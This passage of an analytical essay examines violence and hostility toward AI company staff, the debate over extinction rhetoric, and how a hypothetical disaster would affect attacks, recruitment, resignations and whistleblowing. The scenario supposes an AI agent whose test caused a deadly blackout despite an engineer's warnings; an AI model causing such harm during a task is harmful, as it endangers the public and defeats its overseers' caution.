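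Companies have responded mainly by protecting their leaders. A technology founder quoted by The Information saw at least five guards around Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies increasingly describe spending on their leaders' security as a business necessity rather than a perk, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*. Hardly any company could give thousands of engineers bodyguards, so most employees must rely on guarded offices and not being recognised.

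### The dispute over rhetoric

OpenAI's policy chief has faulted the rhetoric of AI's critics. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document that prosecutors describe, fear of extinction probably affected whom he chose to attack. But he might have become violent even without such warnings, especially if he was psychotic at the time. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none have attacked anybody.

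Executives have spread the same warning. In 2023 Altman signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. He linked the attack to "great anxiety" about AI, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026). Nolan and The New Republic fault the companies for alternately predicting extinction and mass unemployment while offering the public few visible benefits. PauseAI and other campaign groups condemn violence, and their legal protests give frightened people an alternative to it.

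Some researchers think the industry contributes to anti-tech extremism by presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive, which can make people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). This is plausible, because someone who thinks that votes and protests can't work sees fewer peaceful options. But Koopmans and Duyvendak argued that people who saw no chance of stopping nuclear power tended to stop treating it as a problem. Presenting AI as inevitable could therefore make a few people violent and many more passive.

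Experiments offer limited support for the worry that violent language encourages violence. In 2014 the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors in political messages increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but not among people in general. He measured attitudes, not violent behavior. His results are a reason to avoid the language of war and enemies, but not to avoid saying calmly that AI could be dangerous.

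Extinction warnings also can't explain all the attacks. The note in Indianapolis and the graffiti in Montreal were about data centres. Local disputes, fear of extinction and mental illness may each have contributed to different incidents, but there are too few to estimate how much each one matters.

### What a disaster would add

So few people commit violence that even a large change in public anger is only a rough guide to how many attacks to expect. If 10 million Americans hated AI companies and one in 5 million of them would attack someone, there would be two attackers. If a disaster tripled the number of haters and doubled the proportion willing to attack, there would be 12. Nobody can measure proportions that small in advance, but the example shows how attacks could increase sixfold while almost everyone who hated the companies remained peaceful.

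A disaster would also confront AI companies with bereaved people, a group they have hardly faced so far. Most people angry about AI in 2026 feared something that might happen or opposed a building nearby. After the imagined blackout, tens of thousands of people would have lost a relative or close friend. Nearly all would grieve without hurting anyone, and many would want a trial or a public inquiry. But Nielsen's murder is a reason to keep the names of junior staff private during the investigation and after news coverage fades.

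Everyday hostility would affect many more workers. If a company with 5,000 employees had TEPCO's rate of discrimination, more than 500 of them would experience it. The rate could be lower, because TEPCO's employees lived among people who had lost their homes, while most of the agent's developers would live far from the Midwest and could avoid mentioning their employer. Local electricity workers would be much easier to find, and some people might shout at the crews repairing the lines, even though they had nothing to do with the agent. Developers would still face online abuse wherever they lived, particularly if they had defended the company in public.

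Recruitment would probably suffer most among people with other attractive options. In surveys by the Harvard student newspaper, the share of employed graduates going into finance or consulting fell from nearly half in 2007 to about a fifth in 2009. But banks were also hiring far fewer people, so stigma can't explain the whole drop. An AI company that still had money could offer higher salaries, and some applicants might see a disaster as a reason to join and make the next model safer.

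Some AI workers were already resigning in protest or publicly raising serious concerns in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). A disaster would give others a reason to resign, but their departure could make their employers less careful. If 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers worry most about safety, and 30% of them resign but only 5% of the rest do, their share of the staff falls from 20% to about 16%. The people who stay may also become more united against criticism. Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner argued in 1999 that workers in stigmatised jobs often develop a strong shared culture, which helps them dismiss what outsiders say.

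Public anger could make whistleblowers more or less likely to come forward. An engineer who had warned managers about the agent would have a strong moral reason to speak, and a California law in effect since January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But the engineer might also fear being prosecuted, or that strangers would blame anyone connected with the test. Threats against AI workers could silence the people who know best what went wrong, as abuse seems to have silenced some COVID-19 scientists. Investigators would learn more if witnesses could testify without having their names published.
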